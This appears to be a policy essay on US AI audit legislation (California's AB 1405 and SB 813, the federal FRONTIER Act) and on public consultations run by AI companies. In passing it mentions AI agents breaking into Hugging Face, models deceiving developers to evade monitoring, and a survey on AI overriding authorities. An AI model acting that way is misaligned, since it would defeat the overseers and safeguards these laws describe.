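Bauer-Kahan's Assembly Bill (AB) 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out the kinds of AI audit the bill covers without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. Auditors must be independent of the companies they audit and must not retaliate against their own employees for whistleblowing. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

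Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 creates a higher status for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, called independent verification organisations. The text published by GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) sets out how an auditor gets and keeps this status:

1. By January 2028, the Government Operations Agency publishes its criteria, after working groups have helped to identify suitable standards.
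2. The auditor applies, giving its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use.
3. The agency considers its expertise, its independence and how it handles conflicts of interest.
4. Once designated, the organisation reports each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes to its funding.
5. The agency can suspend or end the designation, for example because of misleading reports or poor cybersecurity.

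Using one of these organisations gives developers little legal protection. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its model, an audit under one of the recognised standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court may treat the audit as a sign that the company took care, but the company can still lose. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, an automated summary, indicates that under the first version of the bill, from 2025, certification could have protected developers from liability. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and also to look for whoever granted it most easily.

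Both bills changed a lot before they passed. As late as July 2026, SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, one for meeting the law's minimum requirements and one for substantially exceeding them. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group that supported the bill, described a system in which the state would choose the outcomes and accredited experts would check whether AI systems achieved them. The final law drops the commission and lets applicants propose their own measures, which leaves much of the choice of outcomes to the applicants.

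The commission would have reserved seats for representatives of civil society, workers and a company with fewer than 100 employees. Under the final law, the agency instead consults such groups "as appropriate". The law also gives engineers from competing AI companies a guaranteed place in setting the standards, which the commission plan did not. The agency's working groups must include these engineers and AI safety experts, but need not include anyone who speaks for the people AI systems affect.

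AB 1405 became weaker too. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces summaries of successive versions. In 2025 the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law forbids them to seek or accept such a job only while they are working on the audit. It still bans audits by anyone whose interests or relationships would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

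Licensed accountants gained from the later changes. AB 1405 exempts them from some of its rules if they meet certain conditions, and the state accountancy board will investigate complaints against them. This arrangement makes sense for checking records and controls, and accountants can lose their licences. But an accountant may not know whether a company has made its tests for biological weapons risk too easy.

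### Support, opposition and the risk of capture

The nonprofit Fathom sponsored SB 813, and several AI safety and children's groups supported it. No frontier developer appears on the committee's July list of supporters or opponents. *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill* (Werner, 2025) announced an auditing firm's support for AB 1405, which would officially recognize such firms.

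Citizen Portal reports that the Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 in 2025 as "premature" because AI auditing had no objective standards. The Chamber then opposed SB 813, which would have created such standards, unless it was amended. It argued that seven people could not have enough expertise to set standards for every industry that uses AI. This is a fair criticism, since established standards bodies involve thousands of specialists. But if both of the Chamber's positions had prevailed, California would have had no recognised auditors and no standards for them to apply. TechNet added that developers would face conflicting rules, because Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing similar ideas in different ways.

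Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI, worried that the governor would have too much influence over the commission. The committee responded by giving two of the appointments to the legislature, but legislators later abandoned the commission.

Payment creates a less obvious risk of capture. Under SB 813, a developer can choose its verifier and pay it a market rate, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Suppose a verifier has three clients that pay equal fees. If one leaves after a critical report, the verifier loses a third of its income, even though nobody has broken the rule.

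Ayres and Braithwaite relied on competition to keep public-interest groups honest. Competition among verifiers may make them less honest, because developers choose their verifiers and a lenient one could attract more work. The agency can withdraw a verifier's status, but this will help only if officials can tell a lenient assessment from a good one. Verifiers must send annual reports on their methods and funding, but need not include what they found at each company.

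### Whether transparency was meant to come first

A supporter of these laws could describe them as stages in a plan, with disclosure first, then rules for auditors, and eventually compulsory audits. The July 2025 version of SB 53 did contain such a plan, under which developers would have published their protocols first and faced audits from 2030, once there were enough auditors.

The bill's history suggests that legislators then gave up the second stage, audits, in negotiations. SB 1047 had combined transparency with audits from the beginning, so Wiener had not always thought that audits had to wait. In July 2025 the committee wrote that accountability "should not hinge on a catastrophic safety incident". By September it was attributing the removal of audits to opposition, and it mentioned no plan to restore them.

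Legislators also removed audit clauses from two other California bills, one on companion chatbots and one on AI in health care. By July 2026 the state had not enacted any compulsory AI audit requirement, "despite numerous attempts", according to the committee. This makes it unlikely that SB 53 lost its audit clause because of a careful judgement about frontier models in particular.

The votes on SB 813 fit the same explanation. The Senate first passed the bill 31 to 7, when it still included the commission. After the Assembly removed the commission and the state's own standards, the Senate approved it 37 to 0.

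The shortage of auditors was a problem, and the two laws of 2026 are a sensible response to it. But a first stage should come with a date for the second, as the 2025 plan did by requiring audits from 2030. The new laws set deadlines for recognising verifiers and registering auditors but none for requiring an audit, and SB 813 expressly states that it does not oblige any developer to have one.

Fear of a disaster does not explain the timing very well either. Illinois passed its audit requirement in May 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. California's legislators finished weakening SB 813 after the break-in. When Newsom signed the bill, Sen. Jerry McNerney cited new warnings that advanced AI could pose "real threats to humanity" in his office's announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, but legislators had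 not restored the audit.

A split among the companies more likely explains what happened in Illinois. Two leading developers supported a rule that would also bind their largest competitors, whereas in California the trade associations had mostly spoken for the whole industry. If the split was the reason, Illinois did not need to wait for the auditing profession to mature. Its first audits are due in 2028, and California does not have to open its register of auditors until the following January.

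## The FRONTIER Act and the treatment of smaller developers

California and Illinois reserve their main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would apply a different cutoff nationwide and stop states from setting their own rules on several of the same subjects. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors. Its full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act.

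The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan was instead rewriting the bill in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) noted on 1 December that Obernolte had not yet signed on to her changes. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill in a House with a Democratic majority. Trahan has published only a summary of her revisions, so the July text is still the latest complete version.

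### Three classes of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) classifies developers by the computation they use in training and by their finances. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that uses more than 10^26 operations, even if it has no revenue. It moves into a higher class if it and its affiliates pass two financial tests over the previous 36 months.

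| Class | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | The same, plus a published safety framework, an annual compliance audit, registration, and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
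| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | All of the above, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

Developers in the lowest class have fairly light duties. The report on a new model must give basic facts, such as its release date and intended uses, and the results of any catastrophic risk assessment done under the developer's safety framework. But a developer in this class does not need a framework, so it could apparently publish a complete report without mentioning catastrophic risk.

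The duty to report incidents is more demanding for these companies. Critical incidents include the theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. The Secretary of Commerce can also suspend any frontier developer's model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals.

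The Secretary may not learn in time of a risk that would justify using the FRONTIER Act's strongest power. A licensed verifier that finds such a risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but only very large developers have to hire a verifier. The smallest frontier developers are therefore subject to that power without the check most likely to show officials when to use it.

### Four invented companies

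The effect of the tests is easiest to see with examples. All the figures below are invented, and the money covers 36 months.

| Company | Largest training run | Revenue | AI spending | Class | Annual audit | Licensed verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alder | 8 × 10^25 | $6 billion | $11 billion | None | No | No |
| Birch | 2 × 10^26 | $40 million | $3 billion | Frontier | No | No |
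| Cedar | 2 × 10^26 | $2 billion | $12 billion | Large | Yes | No |
| Elm | 2 × 10^26 | $6 billion | $11 billion | Very large | Yes | Yes |

Birch spends three times as much as the "large" class requires, but its revenue is $10 million too low, so it is exempt from the audit. A laboratory funded by investors could train powerful models for years and remain exempt for the same reason. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, praising the bill for "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments". His reason supports the spending test but not the revenue test. Revenue may be a rough sign of how many people use a company's models, but a dangerous model can be stolen even if it has no customers.

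Cedar spends more than Elm, yet only Elm needs a licensed verifier. Alder has the same finances as Elm but no duties, because its largest training run uses fewer than 10^26 operations. That run would need just over a quarter more computing power to cross the threshold. Alder could not stay under the threshold by stopping the first run early and continuing later, because the bill also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

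That counting rule creates a problem for small firms that adapt other companies' models. Suppose a start-up spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning an open model whose original training took 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The text counts the original run together with any changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". It does not clearly state whether the developer must have done the original run itself, so on a broad reading the start-up has trained a frontier model.

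### An audit of compliance and a judgement of adequacy

The annual audit tests whether a large developer has substantially complied with its own framework. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, while in Illinois the public gets only the summary.

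The licensed verifier has a harder task: judging whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. In the Halden example, the verifier could conclude that two weeks of testing on attacks against waterworks was too short, even if Halden had kept its promise.

A verifier's assessment then goes through several steps:

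1. The verifier sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, at the same time.
2. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will correct any problems.
3. The verifier has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those corrections are adequate.
4. The developer sends the opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original report.

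The government and the company receive the report at the same time, so the company cannot ask for softer wording before officials see it. But the July text does not clearly let officials order a developer to adopt the verifier's recommendations. They could suspend a model over an imminent catastrophe, while a developer with inadequate safeguards might only have to explain itself. Trahan's November revisions would let officials order such a developer to fix its safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

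Very large developers choose their own verifiers, which could reward lenient ones. The bill counters this by requiring officials to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. It also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Few organisations would take the work if one disaster could bankrupt them, but the protection also prevents victims from suing a verifier for ordinary carelessness.

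### Thresholds that officials can only raise

The Under Secretary may raise the computing and financial thresholds by regulation but may not lower them. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase is warranted. The bill requires the Under Secretary to set thresholds that include developers whose activities present a catastrophic risk and exclude those whose activities do not. But if the Under Secretary found that Alder's model could help someone make a biological weapon, the Under Secretary could not include Alder, because only Congress could extend the thresholds to cover it. The Secretary's emergency power would not apply to Alder either.

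Better training methods make it more likely that a company could build a highly capable model without having duties under the bill. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of skill halves every year, a company could match this year's model trained with 1.6 × 10^26 operations by using 8 × 10^25 next year, too few for the bill's duties to apply.

A one-way rule has some advantages. Start-ups and their investors can plan around it, and an agency cannot extend its own authority without going back to Congress. Cheaper hardware will also bring more companies over the computing threshold without any change to the rule. But the rule cannot cover a dangerous model that needed unusually little computing power. The European Commission, by contrast, can extend the EU's systemic-risk duties to models below its computing threshold.

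The main argument for basing rules on computing power is that a company can estimate it before training starts. Nobody can be sure what a model can do until they have trained and tested it, so a rule based on capability might apply only after the danger had arisen. A law could combine the two measures by requiring developers above a fairly low computing threshold to run safety tests, then using the results to determine who needs a framework, an audit or a verifier.

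### What changed between June and July

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. The draft defined large developers by revenue alone, with a threshold of $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says that every large developer would have needed a licensed verifier to check compliance and adequacy every six months.

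The July bill covers more companies than the June version but has lighter requirements for mid-sized ones. A firm with $60 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have been exempt from the June audit but would face an annual one under the July text. Cedar's revenue averages about $670 million a year, so it would probably have needed six-monthly assessments under the June text. Under the July text, it would need only the annual audit, and nobody would have to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. Neither version would cover Birch.

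The sponsors had asked for comments on the draft, and the responses conflicted. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and warned that entrepreneurs could lose trade secrets. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a safety group, thought it would be riskier to go without licensed verifiers than to rely on them. The three classes may be a compromise between these positions, since they keep licensed verifiers but only for a handful of companies.

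The June draft would have protected employees and contractors who reported violations of federal AI law. The July bill has no whistleblower section, although any member of the public can report an incident confidentially. The bill also drops the three-year expiry date that the draft had set for its main duties.

### The burden on smaller developers

Much of the case for sparing small firms has come from people speaking on their behalf. Franklin argued that the bill lets "smaller innovators" build technology instead of dealing with "unnecessary federal red tape". Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a panel in December that inconsistent rules could be especially costly for smaller businesses, and that some might withdraw their services from states where compliance was too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take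 Lead on AI Regulation*). Schruers was arguing for one national standard, which would also help his association's larger members.

His association and other groups had objected to California's revenue threshold because a small company might build a dangerous model. Both positions are consistent with wanting the same rule everywhere, but they differ on whether small firms should be exempt.

The strongest economic argument is that some compliance costs are no lower for smaller companies. A firm that only just counts as large has annual revenue of about $17 million. A basic audit at $600,000, the top of Brundage and colleagues' estimate, would cost 3.6% of that revenue. The same audit would cost a firm that only just counts as very large less than 0.04% of its revenue.

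The burden looks much smaller as a share of spending. To count as large, the first firm must also spend an average of $333 million a year on AI, and $600,000 is less than 0.2% of that. A company that can buy that much computing power can usually afford a basic audit. The cost argument is much stronger for a firm that trains modest models on a few million dollars, but the FRONTIER Act does not cover such a firm.

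Timing may be a bigger problem than money. Once the law had been in force for a year, a growing company would have 90 days after crossing the size threshold to publish a framework, register and hire an auditor. Qualified auditors are scarce, and established companies may already have contracts with the best ones. A firm approaching the threshold might delay a project to stay below it, but it could not stay below by creating subsidiaries, because the bill counts affiliates together.

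Heavy duties could discourage developers from publishing their models' weights, which would leave independent researchers more dependent on invitations to study models. But developers cannot recall weights once they are published, and an emergency order would not remove copies from other people's computers, so checks before release are more important for open models. The FRONTIER Act treats releasing weights as a possible reason for a new risk assessment, and it has no general exemption for open-weight developers. Their duties depend on their size, as with other developers.

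### How far the followers trail

The case for covering smaller developers earlier depends partly on how quickly other developers catch up with the leading ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed the best models by four months. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months.

Suppose a very large developer's model first becomes able to break into a waterworks' control system in January. An open model could do the same between May and August, by the institute's estimate. The large developer's verifier might have written only one or two reports by then, and the developer's safeguards would not stop anyone from using the open model. Under Brundage and colleagues' capability-based definition, whoever trained the open model would be a frontier developer.

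These estimates measure how far open models lag behind the frontier, not how far small developers do, since large companies can publish their weights and start-ups can keep theirs secret. If the open models closest to the frontier come from companies that spend billions, the FRONTIER Act may already cover their developers, and the short lag is a reason to strengthen duties on open releases. It is a reason to lower the size thresholds only if smaller companies can also keep up. The lag can also vary widely between skills, so a model four months behind on average may be further behind in biology.

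The evidence is strong enough that permanently exempting small developers would be risky, but it doesn't show that every one of them needs an annual audit. A cheaper option would be to require any developer whose model is within a few months of the best to test it for the most dangerous capabilities before release. Most small companies would never build a model that advanced.

### Help in place of duties

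Governments can also offer smaller developers resources. According to DLA Piper, the June draft incorporated the CREATE with AI Act, another of Obernolte's bills. The act would set up a shared national pool of computing power and data for AI research. The draft would also have had the Department of Homeland Security coach organisations on reducing AI threats.

The FRONTIER Act contains no such help, and the rest of the draft went into other bills. Saxena reported that the bills assigned to the House Science Committee had cleared it by September, though none had reached the floor. Congress could therefore pass either the help or the duties without the other.

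A shared pool of computers would help a university or start-up train a model, but wouldn't by itself make the model safe. A small developer worried about biological risks also needs experts to design the tests and somewhere secure to run them. The European code at least allows the AI Office to help small companies with outside evaluation. Similar help would benefit a company like Birch, whose models might be dangerous long before its sales reach $50 million.

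### Pre-emption as the price of a federal rule

Technology companies have wanted Congress to override (pre-empt) state AI laws with a federal rule. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The FRONTIER Act offers companies narrower pre-emption in return for federal audits and reporting.

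Under the July text, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. They could still enforce general laws, regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft went further and would have overridden any state law that specifically regulated model development, including California's rule on disclosing training data. Rep. Lori Trahan's office credits criticism from Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, with helping to narrow the provision, and the group now backs the bill.

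The definition of a developer is the most important detail for smaller developers. The federal duties begin at 10^26 operations, but the ban on state rules protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model of any size. Alder would have no federal duties, and no state could make it hire an auditor to examine catastrophic risks. California could not pass its own audit law for the smaller, specialised models that worried Governor Newsom when he vetoed SB 1047.

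Some companies would lose duties they now expect. Illinois would require a frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $200 million in annual AI spending to have an audit from 2028. Under the federal bill, the same developer would need no audit, because its AI spending over 36 months would be $600 million, too little for it to count as large. The word "new" leaves some room to argue about existing laws, but Trahan's office had described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" under the June draft.

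The June draft would have limited pre-emption to three years, but it still met strong opposition. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), 203 state legislators from 42 states warned in a letter that the technology industry would use the provision to attack state protections in court. One signatory, Doug Fiefia, a Republican from Utah, was still objecting in December that three years was "a lifetime in AI". The July text has no end date, so his objection applies more strongly to it. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

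Companies answer that obeying many different laws is costly and confusing. Schruers's association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, but the count covers AI laws of every kind, and the July bill would leave most of them alone. The association also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mainly through extra tax revenue, but this figure depends on the association's assumptions about how quickly businesses adopt AI. State rules on frontier developers have been fairly similar so far. Fiefia's bill, which failed in Utah's Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", used the same computing threshold as California's law and also reserved its heaviest duties for companies with about $500 million in annual revenue.

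Trahan's November revisions would replace the ceiling with a floor, leaving state laws in force if they are more protective than the federal one. Illinois could then keep its audit for the company with $600 million in revenue, and another state might be able to regulate Alder. Developers would still face federal audits but would lose much of the uniformity that made the July bill attractive to them. Without the full text, it is unclear who would decide whether a state law is more protective. For example, a state law that covered more small companies but required weaker audits would be hard to rank against the federal one.

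## Public consultations run by AI companies

Under the FRONTIER Act, an ordinary member of the public could report an incident and read a redacted audit, but could do little else. AI companies have gone further in one respect, by asking people what they think. Malkin and Alnemr (2024), in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, list Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that have commissioned such exercises. The main ones about AI are:

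| Date | Run by | Participants | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | 1,002 American adults | Proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot |
| 2023 to 2024 | OpenAI, through grants | Ten teams, which recruited their own participants | Tested ways for the public to set rules for AI |
| October 2023 | Meta | 1,545 people in four countries | Discussed principles for chatbots |
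| October 2024 | Meta | 887 people in five countries | Discussed how AI agents should treat users |
| 2025 | OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked a model's possible answers |
| November 2025 | Meta and five other companies | 503 people in the United States and India | Discussed what AI agents should be allowed to do |

### A model trained on the public's rules

Anthropic trains its models with a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to prefer responses that fit a written list of principles, its constitution. The company's staff wrote the first list for Claude, borrowing from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried letting the public write one. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they did it:

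1. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the American population by age, gender, income and geography. The researchers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.
2. Participants went to Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, and each participant had to vote on 30 before adding one. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
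3. The researchers removed statements that were duplicates, offensive, irrelevant or impossible to understand. That left 275.
4. They ranked these by how widely different groups agreed with them, and worked down the ranking until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.
5. They merged similar statements and turned them into instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
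6. They trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

To rank statements in the fourth step, software sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. A statement's score was the share of the first group likely to agree with it multiplied by the share of the second. The lowest-scoring statement included in the constitution scored 0.723. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, about three-quarters of all participants would support it, but its score would be 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, too low for inclusion.

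*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". The scoring formula was meant to prevent majority rule. It protects a minority large enough to form its own voting group, but does much less for a smaller one. If blind people made up 2% of each group and all of them rejected a statement that everyone else liked, the statement would still score 0.96. The formula also leaves out whatever the groups disagree about, including things that one group badly wants. It left out less than one might expect, because the gap between "agree" and "disagree" on the median statement was 75 percentage points.

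About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than bad. The model trained on the public constitution (the public model) and the one trained on Anthropic's (the standard model) did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, especially disability. Human raters found the two about equally helpful and the standard model slightly less harmful, a difference that would lead them to prefer it in only about 53 of 100 comparisons. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing had been faked, the public model explained why it was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

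The public model's answers to opinion questions matched the views of every American political group slightly less closely than the standard model's did. The researchers think this is because the public had asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to give an opinion.

The experiment shows that a company can train a model on rules the public wrote without making it noticeably worse. It is weaker evidence that the model obeys those rules, because the researchers had no direct way to measure this. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows specific principles in its constitution. A participant who wanted the AI to be more accessible could see that principle on the list but could not check how much it had affected the model.

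The researchers also had to use their own judgement at several points. For instance, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no way to report anything. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but an AI agent with an email account could make such a report.

Huang and colleagues do not report that Anthropic released the public model as a product, but the exercise had a small effect on Claude. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research.

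### OpenAI's grants and its 2025 study

OpenAI began by paying other people to work out how to consult the public. In May 2023 it offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments with a democratic process for deciding what rules AI should follow, "within the bounds defined by the law", as OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) put it. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), the winners found the work difficult:

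- Public opinion often changed, sometimes from one day to the next.
- People recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI, and most teams struggled to reach people with poor internet access.
- Speech recognition tools worked badly in Tagalog and other Filipino languages, which made it hard to transcribe discussions in the Philippines.
- Every session run by one team, Collective Dialogues, included a few people who strongly opposed any restriction on what an AI assistant could answer. Majority voting always overruled them.

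Collective Dialogues produced guidelines that more than 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported, even on vaccine information. Two teams found that participants became more confident that the public could help guide AI.

OpenAI set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build on this work, but did not announce any change to a model. VentureBeat covered the effort under the headline *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR*.

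The new team's main study, published in August 2025, compared the public's preferences with the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains that participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt on a sensitive subject and gave reasons for their choices. They did not read the Model Spec itself. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and the researchers looked at where the two rankings differed.

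People agreed with the AI's ranking about 80% of the time. If this is the share of answer pairs that people and the AI put in the same order, random guessing would score 50%. The ranking model had also learned from earlier data on human preferences, so it may have favoured popular answers regardless of the Model Spec. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

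The researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes, some written by a person and some by an AI model. OpenAI's internal reviewers accepted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. Unlike most of these consultations, the study affected the rules for a company's actual products. But OpenAI did not show the final proposals to the participants, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views in them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in collective alignment.

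### Meta's community forums

Meta started earlier, with a 2022 pilot in which 257 people in five countries discussed climate misinformation. More than 6,300 people from 32 countries then took part in a forum on bullying in the metaverse, Meta's virtual reality service, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. Meta then turned to generative AI. It publishes the results so that other companies, researchers and governments can use them, as Broxmeyer (2024) explained in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*.

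The forums use a method called deliberative polling, which Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs for Meta. Participants answer a survey, read briefing materials, discuss the subject in groups of eight to ten, question experts, and then answer the survey again. This takes much longer than voting on Polis, but it records what people think after hearing some of the arguments. In the October 2024 forum, another 1,033 people answered both surveys without any discussion, according to the lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). Comparing the two groups shows whether the discussions changed people's minds or opinion was shifting anyway.

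Cohere, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash joined Meta for the November 2025 forum. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that academics and nonprofits checked the briefing materials for balance. One of the nonprofits was the Center for Democracy and Technology, which had criticised the third draft of the European code. Participants liked AI agents for routine tasks, wanted to know when they were dealing with one, and were wary of using them for medical or financial decisions. Meta published these findings in March 2026, and the Stanford lab says that more companies will join another forum later in the year.

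Meta's use of the answers is hard to trace. In its overview of the forums, Meta gives one example of a product change. After the metaverse forum, it offered people who build virtual worlds a tool that automatically detects speech in public areas. Meta says that its forums often deal with long-term questions, so results may take time to influence decisions. That is plausible, but the delay also makes it hard for participants to tell whether anyone listened. Meta chooses the subjects and decides which findings to act on.

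### What the public is asked

These exercises are mostly about how a model should behave. They seldom cover which risks are acceptable, and none covered whether a company should release a model. Participants in Anthropic's exercise wrote rules for a chatbot they could assume would exist. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not cover governance or organisational decisions, and worry that their method could distract people from work on them.

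OpenAI was more explicit about the limits of public influence. Its Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, with the company's platform-level rules above anything a customer or user asks for. OpenAI warned that the higher a rule ranked, the less likely it was to adopt a public proposal to change it, especially at platform level. The public therefore had more influence over settings that users can often change themselves than over limits that apply to everyone.

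The November 2025 forum is a partial exception. Participants said they would be more open to agents handling medical and financial tasks with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes this as a preference about autonomy, but it is also a judgement about acceptable risk. That risk falls mainly on the person who chooses to use the agent, and nobody asked the participants what risk a company may impose on people who never use its products.

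Some of OpenAI's grant teams also discussed topics other than AI behaviour. In their discussions with a local government and other groups, people were cautious about how much power democratic institutions should give AI systems and the companies that develop them.

The clearest exceptions come from outside the companies. The Collective Intelligence Project runs international surveys called Global Dialogues. In one survey, 28% of participants agreed that an AI system should override rules or authorities if it calculated that this would lead to a better outcome. The organisation's *Democracy and AI* says that the British and American AI safety institutes used the surveys to help decide what to evaluate. If the organisation's own account is accurate, public opinion has had some influence on which risks evaluators look for.

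In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss the proposals in Colorado's AI act, according to its *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The act regulates algorithms that make decisions about people rather than generative AI, but the lab used much the same method as in Meta's forums to consult the public about regulation.

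### Who gets consulted in ordinary AI projects

Large consultations are unusual. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, studied more typical commercial projects. They first read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, such as the OECD and Amnesty International, to see why the organisations recommend involving stakeholders. Twenty-six of the 29 wanted to give affected people more power over decisions.

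The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI, 99 of them recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Respondents answered most questions about one particular system they had worked on, which made it harder for them to describe good intentions instead of what they actually did. The researchers also interviewed ten of the respondents for about an hour each.

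| Group | Respondents whose system affected this group | Respondents who involved it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People affected by the system who do not use it | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

By these figures, about 42 of the 130 respondents worked on systems that affected non-users, and about 14 involved non-users. Even if all 14 were among the 42, two-thirds of the 42 had left non-users out. By comparison, 58% of all respondents had involved typical users. Respondents who expected a system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group, although a sample this small could easily miss a modest difference.

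Respondents involved outsiders mostly for commercial reasons. More than half wanted to understand outsiders' needs, while 11% wanted to give affected people some control. Consultation also tended to come late, when a prototype already existed and only details could change. One interviewee had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group but found that management cared only about bad publicity.

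The sample was mostly male and British, and it covered many kinds of AI work, so the percentages may not apply to frontier developers. The recruitment notice mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people interested in it. If so, the true figures for the industry could be lower.

### Consultation without power

Companies offered these consultations largely voluntarily. OpenAI announced its grants the same month the White House summoned the heads of the leading AI companies, so it may have hoped to impress politicians, but there is little sign that anyone forced it to act. It also had little reason to resist, since the grants cost $1 million in total and the results did not bind the company, whereas an evaluator with the right to publish can seriously harm a company.

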